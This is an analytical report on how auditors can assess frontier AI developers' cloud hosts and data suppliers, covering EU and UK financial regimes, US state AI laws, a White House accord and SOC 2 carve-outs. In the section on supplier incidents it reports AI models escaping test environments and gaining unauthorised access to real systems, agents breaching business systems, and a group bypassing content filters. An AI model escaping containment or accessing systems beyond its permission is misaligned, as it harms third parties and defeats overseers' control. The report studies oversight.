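Under the second part of DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee some technology providers directly. They designate a provider as critical based on how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers depend on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, and the authorities used these registers to find the providers that many banks depend on. There is no comparable register of where developers keep frontier models. If developers had to file one, a supervisor could at least see which cloud companies held several models.

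One of the three authorities becomes a critical provider's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the provider withholds information or obstructs an investigation, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 billion, that would be:

€365 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 = €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months.

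The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a provider just for rejecting a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer makes that public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, so here too the pressure on the provider comes through its customers.

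In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 critical providers. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as two data centre landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty's European business. Each of Anthropic's main hosts therefore already answers to a financial overseer in Europe. OpenAI's hosts include Microsoft and Oracle, but also CoreWeave, which the authorities did not designate. CoreWeave specialises in AI computing and may matter a good deal to a frontier developer but little to banks.

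This oversight is of limited use to an AI auditor because its purpose is to keep financial services running. An overseer might examine how Microsoft controls its administrators, but it would do so to judge whether a failure could disrupt banks, and it might never look at the machines that hold a frontier model. The overseer is also bound by professional secrecy about what it learns, and the law gives it no role in supplying evidence to a developer's auditor.

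Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates a provider if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated provider must map the resources behind its services, manage risks from its own suppliers, test its response to severe disruption and report major incidents. It must also assess itself every year and share a summary with the financial companies it serves. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can commission expert reviews and direct a provider to do something or stop doing it. They cannot fine a provider, but they can criticise it publicly and limit the services it provides to financial companies.

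The power to give directions makes the British regime stronger than DORA on paper. Parliament can create such powers quickly, but a provider has no duties under them until the Treasury designates it, and a year after the rules took effect the Treasury had designated nobody. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers on which the financial sector depends.

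### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Financial supervisors oversee cloud companies because of the services they supply to banks. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors proposed four roles for cloud companies in helping regulators oversee AI developers. The proposal starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them in the data centres of a few large companies. These companies already know who their customers are and meter what each one uses.

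As securers, cloud companies would protect models and the machines that hold them. As record keepers, they would keep information about customers and their computing use for regulators. As verifiers, they would check customers' statements, such as how much computing a training run used. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off a customer that broke the rules. The first three roles would help an auditor. In the compute accounting example, the developer's auditor can't be sure that the cloud company will supply its billing records, but a legal duty to keep and disclose them would remove that uncertainty. The fourth role would give a cloud company power over its own customers, including some that compete with it.

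American officials tried parts of this idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025. That month the department also issued export rules that would have set security conditions for some operators of advanced chips abroad, but in May it announced that it would rescind them.

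California came closest to imposing a general duty on cloud companies when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required any company that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly to how it regulated developers. When the legislature returned to frontier AI the next year, it dropped the duties on cloud companies.

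### Whom the AI laws reach

That second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to developers that exceed its computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require an audit or place any duty on the company that hosts the weights, but it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. A developer that promised secure weights without knowing what its host's administrators could do would be taking a legal risk that depended on the host's controls.

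New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. It also regulates large developers, which must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks, so it has experience with companies that outsource, but the Act does not extend the office's oversight to a developer's hosting providers.

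Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, with rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The developer must still commission the audit and answer for it. If the auditor needs records from a data centre that another company owns, the developer can give access only as far as its contract with that company allows.

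Some of the new state laws address auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits, while SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a commission to recommend a licensing law. Auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to do this work, as Transparency Coalition points out, but a licence to audit does not give them the right to enter a cloud company's building.

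The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the cloud and data providers discussed here. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights and, in many cases, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The register would give an auditor the list of hosts needed to begin a carve-out. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code, but their commitments apply to models they develop, not to those they host for others.

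Two other European laws come closer to placing duties on the host. For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the system's developer and the suppliers of its components and services, specifying the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. DORA takes a similar approach, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for developers of general-purpose models. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity applies directly to cloud companies and data centres, and national authorities can inspect them and order security audits. However, those authorities examine the security of the service in general, and a model's developer has no right to their findings.

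Congress had not passed any frontier AI law by early December 2026. That month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also station government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could read a developer's permissions and training logs, but would need further power to see what a separate cloud company's technicians did with the servers.

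### The White House accord

Six companies committed to hiring auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement published on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

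The accord sets out four steps. The companies promise "robust internal controls" to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They also promise to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An "independent external auditor" will assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

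The companies later agreed on deadlines with a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House published these deadlines, which do not cover the audit itself, on 3 December. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

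A company could hire an auditor in December but might not have minimum standards until the end of January, and an auditor needs criteria before agreeing to give an opinion. The first contracts may therefore be for advice or preparation. A Type 2 style opinion would take longer. If the standards took effect on 31 January and the auditor tested six months of operation, then took three months to report, as ANS's auditor did, the opinion would appear around the end of October 2027.

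The published commitments also let each company choose the criteria, so six auditors could give favourable opinions on six different sets of controls. They do not specify how much assurance the auditor should provide, who qualifies as an auditor, or whether the results will be public. They also leave out the companies' suppliers, so a developer could still meet its commitment with an audit that examines its internal controls and carves out every cloud company.

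The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave are all absent from the lists of signatories given by Rugaber and colleagues and by Hiscott and Hendrycks.

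OpenAI has therefore promised to hire an auditor, but none of the three outside hosts named earlier has promised under the accord to admit one. Anthropic is in the same position with Amazon and Microsoft. Either developer can still ask a cloud company that stayed out of the accord for an audit clause, and the company may accept, but the developer cannot cite a shared commitment to support its request.

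Google did sign, and it hosts Anthropic's models as well as its own. Its promise concerns controls over models, which most naturally means Google's own models, so its auditor could examine who has access to Gemini's weights without looking at the machines that run Claude. Similarly, an audit of Nvidia's controls over its own AI models would not necessarily cover the keys that certify its chips for hardware attestation.

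### An audit clause for model weights

If no law covers the host, a developer has to get access through its contract. Large cloud companies already offer banks special terms that give them and their supervisors audit rights, despite the practical problems of letting auditors into a shared building. A developer could start from DORA's terms and adapt them to address the theft of model weights.

A useful clause would name the services and sites where the weights may be and require the cloud company to announce any move. It would give the developer's auditor the approval and command records for every administrator session on those machines. To protect other tenants, someone independent of both companies could draw the sample of sessions from the unedited list. Landlords and other subcontractors would have to grant the same access.

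The clause would also need to remain in force after the contract ends. If the developer stops using the cloud company in June and its auditor reports the following March, the auditor will still need proof that the cloud company deleted the backup copies, so the cloud company must keep its logs until then.

Finally, the developer needs a remedy it would be willing to use. Developers often commit to years of payments to secure chips, so if a cloud company refuses an inspection and the only remedy is to terminate the contract, the developer may tolerate the refusal. A smaller remedy, such as the right to move the weights elsewhere and stop paying for the affected machines, would be more credible. The auditor should read the remedies as carefully as the access terms, because a right that the developer cannot realistically enforce is unlikely to produce evidence.

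The largest developers might win such terms because they rent so many chips, but smaller ones probably would not. A legislature could help by borrowing DORA's first approach. Illinois, for example, could amend its audit law so that a frontier developer may keep weights only with a host that has accepted listed audit terms. The state would regulate only the developer, and every host that wanted frontier developers as customers would have a reason to accept. But hosts might refuse while chips are scarce, and developers would then have to break the law or lose computing power. A developer that needs 100,000 connected chips has far fewer alternatives than banks did, since banks could choose among ordinary cloud services and had a long transition period.

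### Objections to supervising the provider

Under direct supervision, as with a shared examiner, one mistake would affect every developer in the building, and developers' auditors might look less carefully because they assumed the supervisor had checked. The supervisor's files would also show where the most valuable models are, which would make it a target for spies. It can reduce the spying risk by keeping site records separate and never holding weights or keys. Overreliance by auditors is harder to prevent, since people tend to read official oversight as approval. Britain's rules address this by restricting how a critical third party may refer to its designation in marketing. An AI auditor should likewise treat the fact of supervision as background and rely only on the supervisor's findings about specific controls.

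Cost is a weaker objection for large cloud companies than for their smaller competitors. Critical providers under DORA pay fees to cover their oversight. Like a pooled audit, a supervisor's examination would replace several separate ones, so the total cost could well fall. But a small AI cloud with two developers as customers would have to spread a similar fixed cost over much less revenue, and might leave the market or raise its prices. DORA avoids this problem by designating only critical providers. However, a provider's size is a poor guide to the risk of stolen weights, because a thief needs only one copy and may prefer the smallest host. A threshold based on which models a provider holds would suit that risk better than one based on market share.

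A national supervisor also has much less power abroad. Under DORA, financial companies may not keep using a non-EU provider designated as critical unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of the designation. Even then, the lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object. Britain does not require a local subsidiary. If OpenAI keeps a copy of a model in Japan, an American supervisor would need the host's consent or Japan's help to inspect the site. An audit clause works better across borders because it binds the host wherever the machines are, though it cannot override local laws on secrecy or security.

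The hardest cases involve cloud companies with an interest in the developer's success or failure. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. All three also build their own models. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that such partnerships can give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about developers.

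A cloud company that has invested in a customer may be slow to report that the customer exceeded a declared training run, because the report could reduce the value of its stake. One that competes with a customer might use its duty to monitor as an excuse to study the customer's computing use, or cut off the customer to gain a commercial advantage. The same company can have both motives. These conflicts are a serious argument against Heim and co-authors' proposal to make cloud companies verifiers and enforcers. They are a weaker argument against requiring cloud companies to secure machines and keep records, as long as someone independent reads the records.

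The conflicts also make supervision more necessary. An executive who would back the kind of theft Habryka described could also tell staff to obstruct the developer's auditor. Under a contract, the developer could only sue, months later. A supervisor with the power to enter without the executive's permission could arrive while the records still existed.

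## Whether cloud providers' reports test what claims about a model need

An auditor who carves out a cloud company's controls assumes that someone else has tested them. The large cloud companies do pay auditors to test these controls, but the tests are designed for the common needs of thousands of customers. Whether those tests are enough depends on the claim about the model and on how much of the developer's system runs on other companies' machines.

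### Who hosts whom

Google runs Gemini largely on its own chips in its own data centres, and xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis for its own models. Meta also builds data centres, but in 2025 it agreed to rent more capacity from CoreWeave and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on other companies' data centres. OpenAI uses Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, keeps a copy of Anthropic's list of subprocessors, the companies that handle personal data on its behalf. The list names Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products worldwide.

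Developers publish these lists for privacy reasons, and an auditor cannot use them as an inventory of where weights are held. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic's list does not specify which cloud handles which kind of data, or in which region. A company that rented out machines only for training might never handle customer data, and would then have no reason to be on the list.

Auditors of Google and Anthropic could use identical wording to say that the company's controls over access to its model weights had operated effectively from January to June, even if their opinions covered different tasks. The earlier table on encryption keys had seven tasks, three for the developer, three for the cloud company and one that neither had taken on. If Anthropic's auditor carved out the cloud companies' controls, the opinion would cover only the developer's three tasks. At Google, one management is responsible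 for all seven, so the auditor could test six and would have a good chance of discovering that nobody did the seventh.

A developer that owns its data centres can still leave them out of the audit. Google could limit the examination to its AI division and treat the division that runs the data centres as a subservice organization, since accounting rules allow a related company to be one. But Google's chief executive can order both divisions to cooperate, so Google would have a weaker excuse for leaving the data centres out than a developer that rents them.

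### What outsiders can learn from the reports

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put its full *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) online. The report covers the design of METR's security controls as of 1 August 2025. It names AWS as the subservice organization that provides hosting, and its description refers to complementary controls, as a carve-out report does. A frontier developer's report could accurately describe AWS in the same way, but AWS would then be protecting model weights, whereas at METR it mostly protects files and test results.

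Developers disclose less. OpenAI says its 2025 report covered 1 January to 30 June 2025 and examined controls over security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for its API and three business versions of ChatGPT. Customers can now also get a 2026 report. A reader needs the full report to learn which providers OpenAI carved out and what it assumes they do. The same is true of Microsoft's report on Azure OpenAI, which Salesforce shares only under confidentiality terms.

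OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) organises the scope of the company's audits by product, so a business can check whether the version of ChatGPT it bought was examined. Training clusters and stores of unreleased weights are not products, though the weights may be the company's most valuable files. The list therefore does not show whether the auditor examined either.

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports among the credentials for its commercial products and supplies copies on request. According to an unsigned April 2026 table on stateofai.pages.dev, the scope is security, availability and confidentiality over the previous twelve months. A customer should confirm this scope in the report itself.

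Amazon, Google and Microsoft also publish SOC 3 reports on their clouds for anyone to read. A SOC 3 report contains management's assertion and the auditor's opinion, but no list of tests and results. Readers can therefore check which period and services it covers, but not whether the tests found exceptions.

A summary of an audit opinion can also omit its conditions. Texas certifies cloud services before state agencies use them. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), the document that accompanies Claude's certificate, describes Claude for Enterprise as hosted within Anthropic's SOC 2-assessed production environment. An official who read only that phrase could conclude that Anthropic's auditor had examined the hosts.

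### Five claims set against the evidence

The table sets five claims that a developer might make against what auditors normally test at a cloud company.

| Claim | How far it depends on the provider | What an ordinary SOC 2 report on the cloud tests |
|---|---|---|
| In tests, the model fell short of a stated dangerous ability | Hardly at all, unless the provider runs the test environment | Nothing about the model; only the general security of the machines |
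| The provider's own staff could not read the weights | Almost entirely | Staff vetting, approval of access and entry to buildings, sampled across all customers |
| Customers receive the model that evaluators tested | Little on the developer's own service; heavily on a resale platform | Approval of software changes, but not which model answered a request |
| The developer carried out no undisclosed training run | On the usage records of every provider it rents from | At most the accuracy of metering, and not one customer's use |
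| Safeguards were active on every sales route | Heavily, wherever a platform filters, logs or identifies customers | Only the safeguards that the platform lists among its controls |

The carve-out, which leaves the cloud company's controls out of the audit, is easiest to defend for the first claim. If evaluators report that a model could not complete a set of cyberattacks, the cloud company's guards and badge readers have almost no bearing on whether the evaluators are right.

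For the second claim, cloud reports are useful but too general. The provider's auditor draws samples from the whole company, so one customer's machines may not be in them. Suppose a cloud company's administrators opened 20,000 sessions during the year, 100 of them on the developer's servers, and the auditor examined 40 sessions at random. The chance that none of the 40 involved the developer is:

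(1 − 100/20,000)^40 = 0.995^40 ≈ 82%.

A clean result would still be good evidence about how the company handles its administrators in general, but weaker evidence about a cluster with unusual hardware and its own repair team. Also, testing whether a manager approved each session does not show what the administrator could read during the session.

In 2023 Amazon published a more specific report, a review by the security firm NCC Group of Nitro, the hardware and software that Amazon's newer servers run on. NCC Group found no gap in the design that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff cannot log in to these servers and read a customer's memory. This is better evidence for a claim about weights than most of what a SOC 2 report contains. However, NCC Group reviewed a design, so its conclusion is closer to a Type 1 opinion than a Type 2, and it is not evidence about Microsoft's, Google's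 or CoreWeave's machines.

The third claim would fit best under processing integrity, the SOC 2 category that covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. OpenAI's 2025 report covered only the other four categories. Adding this one would help only if management described the right control, such as an automatic check that each response comes from the model the customer requested. An auditor could then test that check on the developer's own service, but would need the platform's cooperation to test it anywhere else.

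Cloud providers' reports do not help an auditor detect undisclosed training runs, because each provider gives the same report to all its customers and would breach its duty of confidentiality if it revealed how many chips one of them had used. The auditor has to get the developer's billing records from each provider instead.

The cloud provider's existing report therefore supports a carve-out well for claims about what a model can do, partly for claims about the secrecy of its weights, and very little for the other claims in the table. If an auditor gave one opinion on all five claims and carved out the cloud in a single sentence, readers would have to work out these differences themselves.

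### Assigning each task to somebody

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas. It extends the alliance's older matrix for cloud computing and adds an area on model security. For each objective, it indicates who is responsible: the cloud provider, the model supplier, the company that runs a platform for using models, the application developer, the final customer, or several of them together.

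An auditor could look for missing tasks by going through the matrix, which neither the cloud company nor the developer wrote, and asking who performs each task. Unlike comparing the two companies' lists, this would reveal a task missing from both, provided that the matrix contained it.

The matrix is less useful where companies share a task. If it assigns the review of privileged access to both the cloud provider and the developer, each may review only its own staff, which could leave the gap over cloud administrators open. The contract still has to name the person who reads the log. One company may also have several roles. Google supplies Gemini, rents out computers and sells Claude through its own platform, so its duties for Claude differ from its duties for Gemini even when both models run in the same building.

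The matrix by itself is not evidence that any control works. The alliance also has a self-assessment questionnaire based on it, which is useful for planning an audit but is still the provider's own account. If a cloud company's auditor added the relevant objectives to the criteria for its yearly examination, customers would have test results for them. That would improve the carve-out considerably without bringing in another auditor.

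### Safeguards on every sales route

Claude reaches customers by several routes, and the safeguards against misuse can differ between them. Some filters judge one request at a time, while others compare requests over days or weeks, because a cyberattack can consist of steps that each look harmless. Comparing requests over time requires stored conversations, but many banks, hospitals and law firms pay for a service that stores none.

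Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes keeping conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's safeguards look for signs of misuse. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and its three cloud partners. It plans to support the system on its own products and on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic also lists Claude Platform on AWS separately from Bedrock, so a claim about "Claude on Amazon" would not identify a single set of controls.

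Anthropic announced the system on 1 September 2026 and said that eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the public beta opened on 24 November. An auditor reporting on the whole autumn would therefore have to separate customers whose conversations Anthropic could compare over time from those whose conversations nobody had kept. A claim that Anthropic monitored all its customers for misuse spread over many requests would have been too broad for those months.

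The arrangement also leaves evidence with a third company, the customer. If the customer deletes the stored conversations or sets the wrong permissions, the safeguards may have nothing to examine. Accountants would call keeping the storage intact a complementary user entity control, and the developer's auditor would have to either make the conclusion conditional on it or find a way to test it. The developer could record, for each customer and route, whether its detector had received the data it expected. An auditor could test those records without reading any conversations.

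Two incidents at Anthropic show why testing one route once is not enough. The company rewrites some of Fable 5's intermediate text so that rivals learn less by training their own models on it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk report, a bug weakened this protection on one route for a few days after the model's launch. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) describes an eleven-month gap in the filters for contractors' traffic. Anthropic controlled the safeguard in both cases, but on a resale platform it may have to learn of such a fault from the platform.

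A platform can also catch misuse that the developer would miss. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen access keys to reach Azure OpenAI and had built software to get around its content filters. Microsoft had found the activity that July and cut off the stolen keys. Because Microsoft controlled the keys and logs, OpenAI's auditor could have examined all of OpenAI's own controls without finding out how well Microsoft's controls worked.

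### What developers promise about partners' machines

The claims that auditors examine will most likely come from developers' safety policies, which cover partners' machines only briefly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was relatively specific. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. An auditor could have asked for that document for each cloud.

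The main text of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, has no such requirement. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and a designated officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but does not assess substantive outcomes. The reviewer could therefore confirm that the officer had read the contract with Microsoft without learning whether Microsoft's controls would prevent theft.

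Other developers' frameworks are even less specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives examples of security controls for its more capable models, including supplier checks and independent audits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on the attackers a developer should be able to resist. Neither sets out separate tests for each outside host, although Google needs them less.

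The public argument over cloud insiders shows why this vagueness is a problem. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Habryka argues from both ordinary usage and the policy's text that a cloud company's staff are not insiders. The policy lists internal employees and corporate espionage teams as separate groups of attackers, and he thinks a cloud company's espionage team fits the second group. If such staff counted as insiders, he argues, Anthropic could give its unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive and still keep its promise if that person stole them. Habryka also thinks it unlikely that Anthropic can see its cloud hosts' cameras or check that nobody has tampered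 with their entry logs. He gave a 75% chance that a neutral third party would prefer his reading.

The Anthropic employee on the other side cited the US government's definition of insider threats, which is not limited to employees. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that companies already have their own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. His main concern at the time was small groups of terrorists. He also said he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems, when he had meant authorised access to the weights.

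The choice between those readings changes what Anthropic would have to prove. If "sophisticated insider" means everyone with access to the systems, the promise does not cover the cloud provider's technicians, and an auditor needs no evidence about them. If it means only people with authorised access to the weights, Anthropic has promised to stop a technician who can open the server but has no permission to read the model. The employee said his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though the judgement was not his to make. Habryka replied that in that case his original objection stood, because he thought many senior people at a company like Google could get the weights out.

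Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Both sides think theft by a host is unlikely, but an auditor cannot give an opinion on a promise to resist corporate espionage teams by estimating how tempted Microsoft's executives are to steal. The auditor would need evidence of what Microsoft's staff could do, and most of that evidence is in Microsoft's records.

The latest risk report did not end the uncertainty. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still counts corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 addresses and still excludes sophisticated insiders. It expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. It lists ten controls over its weights and has redacted caveats on six, without saying which.

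Most of the ten controls govern Anthropic's own people and accounts. These include two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware security keys, and a list of the software allowed to run. A few rely on the cloud company to enforce a setting that Anthropic chooses, such as where its storage may be located or how often a privileged account must log in again. Limits on outgoing data would slow down anyone stealing the weights over the network, regardless of their employer. None of the ten is aimed specifically at a technician employed by the host who has physical access to an open server.

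The list is still useful to an auditor because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to either keep to the safeguards in its risk reports or report noteworthy changes. An auditor could test all ten on Anthropic's side, then ask what the cloud company would have to do for each one to work.

### Incidents that came through suppliers

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in less than twelve hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and that the agents got in through ordinary software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. By Cathedral's account, they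 reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of these systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

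For a claim about the weights, the makers of Anthropic's sales and personnel software would normally be ordinary vendors, so Anthropic's auditor would have had no reason to test or even name them. If Anthropic's account is right, the incident supports leaving them out, since the agents never got from the business software to the weights. But it also shows the limits of doing so, because a thief might use messages about unreleased models to work out which employees to target and which systems to look for, even if the software that held the messages played no part in storing the weights.

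The incident is poor evidence that controls at carved-out suppliers failed, because neither company has named the software or the flaws. The fault may have been in a supplier's product, or Anthropic may have set the product up badly. In the second case, the failure would be in a complementary user entity control, which Anthropic's own auditor could have tested. Until somebody publishes those details, neither side in the debate over carve-outs should rely heavily on the incident.

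An earlier set of incidents is clearer because Anthropic identified the supplier and the cause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from, or while working with, an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment.

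By September, Anthropic had expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts, and the number of affected evaluations had risen to four, all built by the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Here an outside firm operated an important control, the barrier between the test and the internet, and it failed. A report on AWS or Azure would not have revealed the failure, because the fault was in the environment the testing firm had set up. A SOC 2 report on the testing firm might have revealed it, if the auditor had tried to reach the internet from inside that environment. Sampling past runs would probably have missed it. If each of the three incidents was a single run, an auditor who picked 40 of the 141,006 runs at random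 would have had less than one chance in a thousand of choosing an affected one. For rare failures like this, testing the barrier directly is much better than checking a sample of runs.

The incidents also qualify the first row of the table. A result about dangerous abilities normally depends little on any provider, but these tests relied on an outside firm to prevent harm to other people. An auditor could accept the scores and still have to report that the tests had not been contained.

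None of these cases involved a cloud company losing control of its own systems. The best public example of that is from 2023, when hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge credentials for customers' email accounts, and read the mail of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had favourable audit reports on its cloud services at the time of the intrusion.

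The theft shows that a customer can keep a perfect list of approved users and still lose its data, because the provider holds a key that overrides the list. The theft involved email, so it is not evidence that anyone could take model weights from Azure in the same way. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed logs that it paid extra for and many other customers did not have. A developer's auditor can check whether the developer gets logs that detailed from each of its hosts, and whether anyone reads them, even if a host gives the auditor no access.

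## Whether data suppliers can be treated like cloud providers

After the 2023 email theft, Microsoft could retire the stolen key and issue another. If a developer discovers that its data supplier's workers made up their answers, it can drop the supplier just as quickly, but the model it has already trained still contains whatever it learned from those answers.

### Why a fault in data outlasts the audit period

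A claim about who could read the model weights from January to June needs evidence about the cloud company's controls during those months. A Type 2 report can supply that evidence. If a control failed in March and worked again from April, the claim can still be true for April to June.

An audit report on a data supplier needs to cover the months when the supplier produced the data. Suppose a supplier's experts write 20,000 tasks between October 2024 and March 2025. The developer trains a model on them that summer and sells the model throughout 2026. A clean report on the supplier for 2026 would cover different tasks, perhaps written by different experts. The developer's auditor needs a report covering October 2024 to March 2025, and will need it again in 2027 if the developer reuses the tasks for its next model. A gap letter doesn't help, because it covers the months after a report's period,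 and these tasks were written before it. If the supplier had no auditor at the time, the developer's auditor has to work from whatever records the supplier kept.

Cloud failures can also do lasting harm, since nobody can recall stolen weights. But theft doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect later claims about what the model learned or how it behaves. A developer can sometimes undo a data fault. If the bad items entered near the end of training, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the last stages. If they entered at the start, it has to repeat most of the training. Either way, it must first find out which items were bad and which models it trained on them.

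### What suppliers sell to developers

The most familiar product is licensed text, which publishers and online forums that own it sell to developers for training. The trade now extends to private work records. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the American data company Mercor has looked for start-ups that failed or were acquired, seeking their code, emails, Slack messages, shared documents and recorded video meetings at prices of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

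Human ratings come from people who read a model's replies and score them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long Chinese report on this work from 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya. Mercor hired her to judge the tone of chatbot conversations and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

In an earlier Mercor project, Katya was one of several hundred people writing expert tasks. Each task took hours to write and consisted of a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Developers pay for these lists because a computer can check whether a program runs, but there is no comparable automatic test for a financial analysis. Recruiters have offered a civil rights attorney $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

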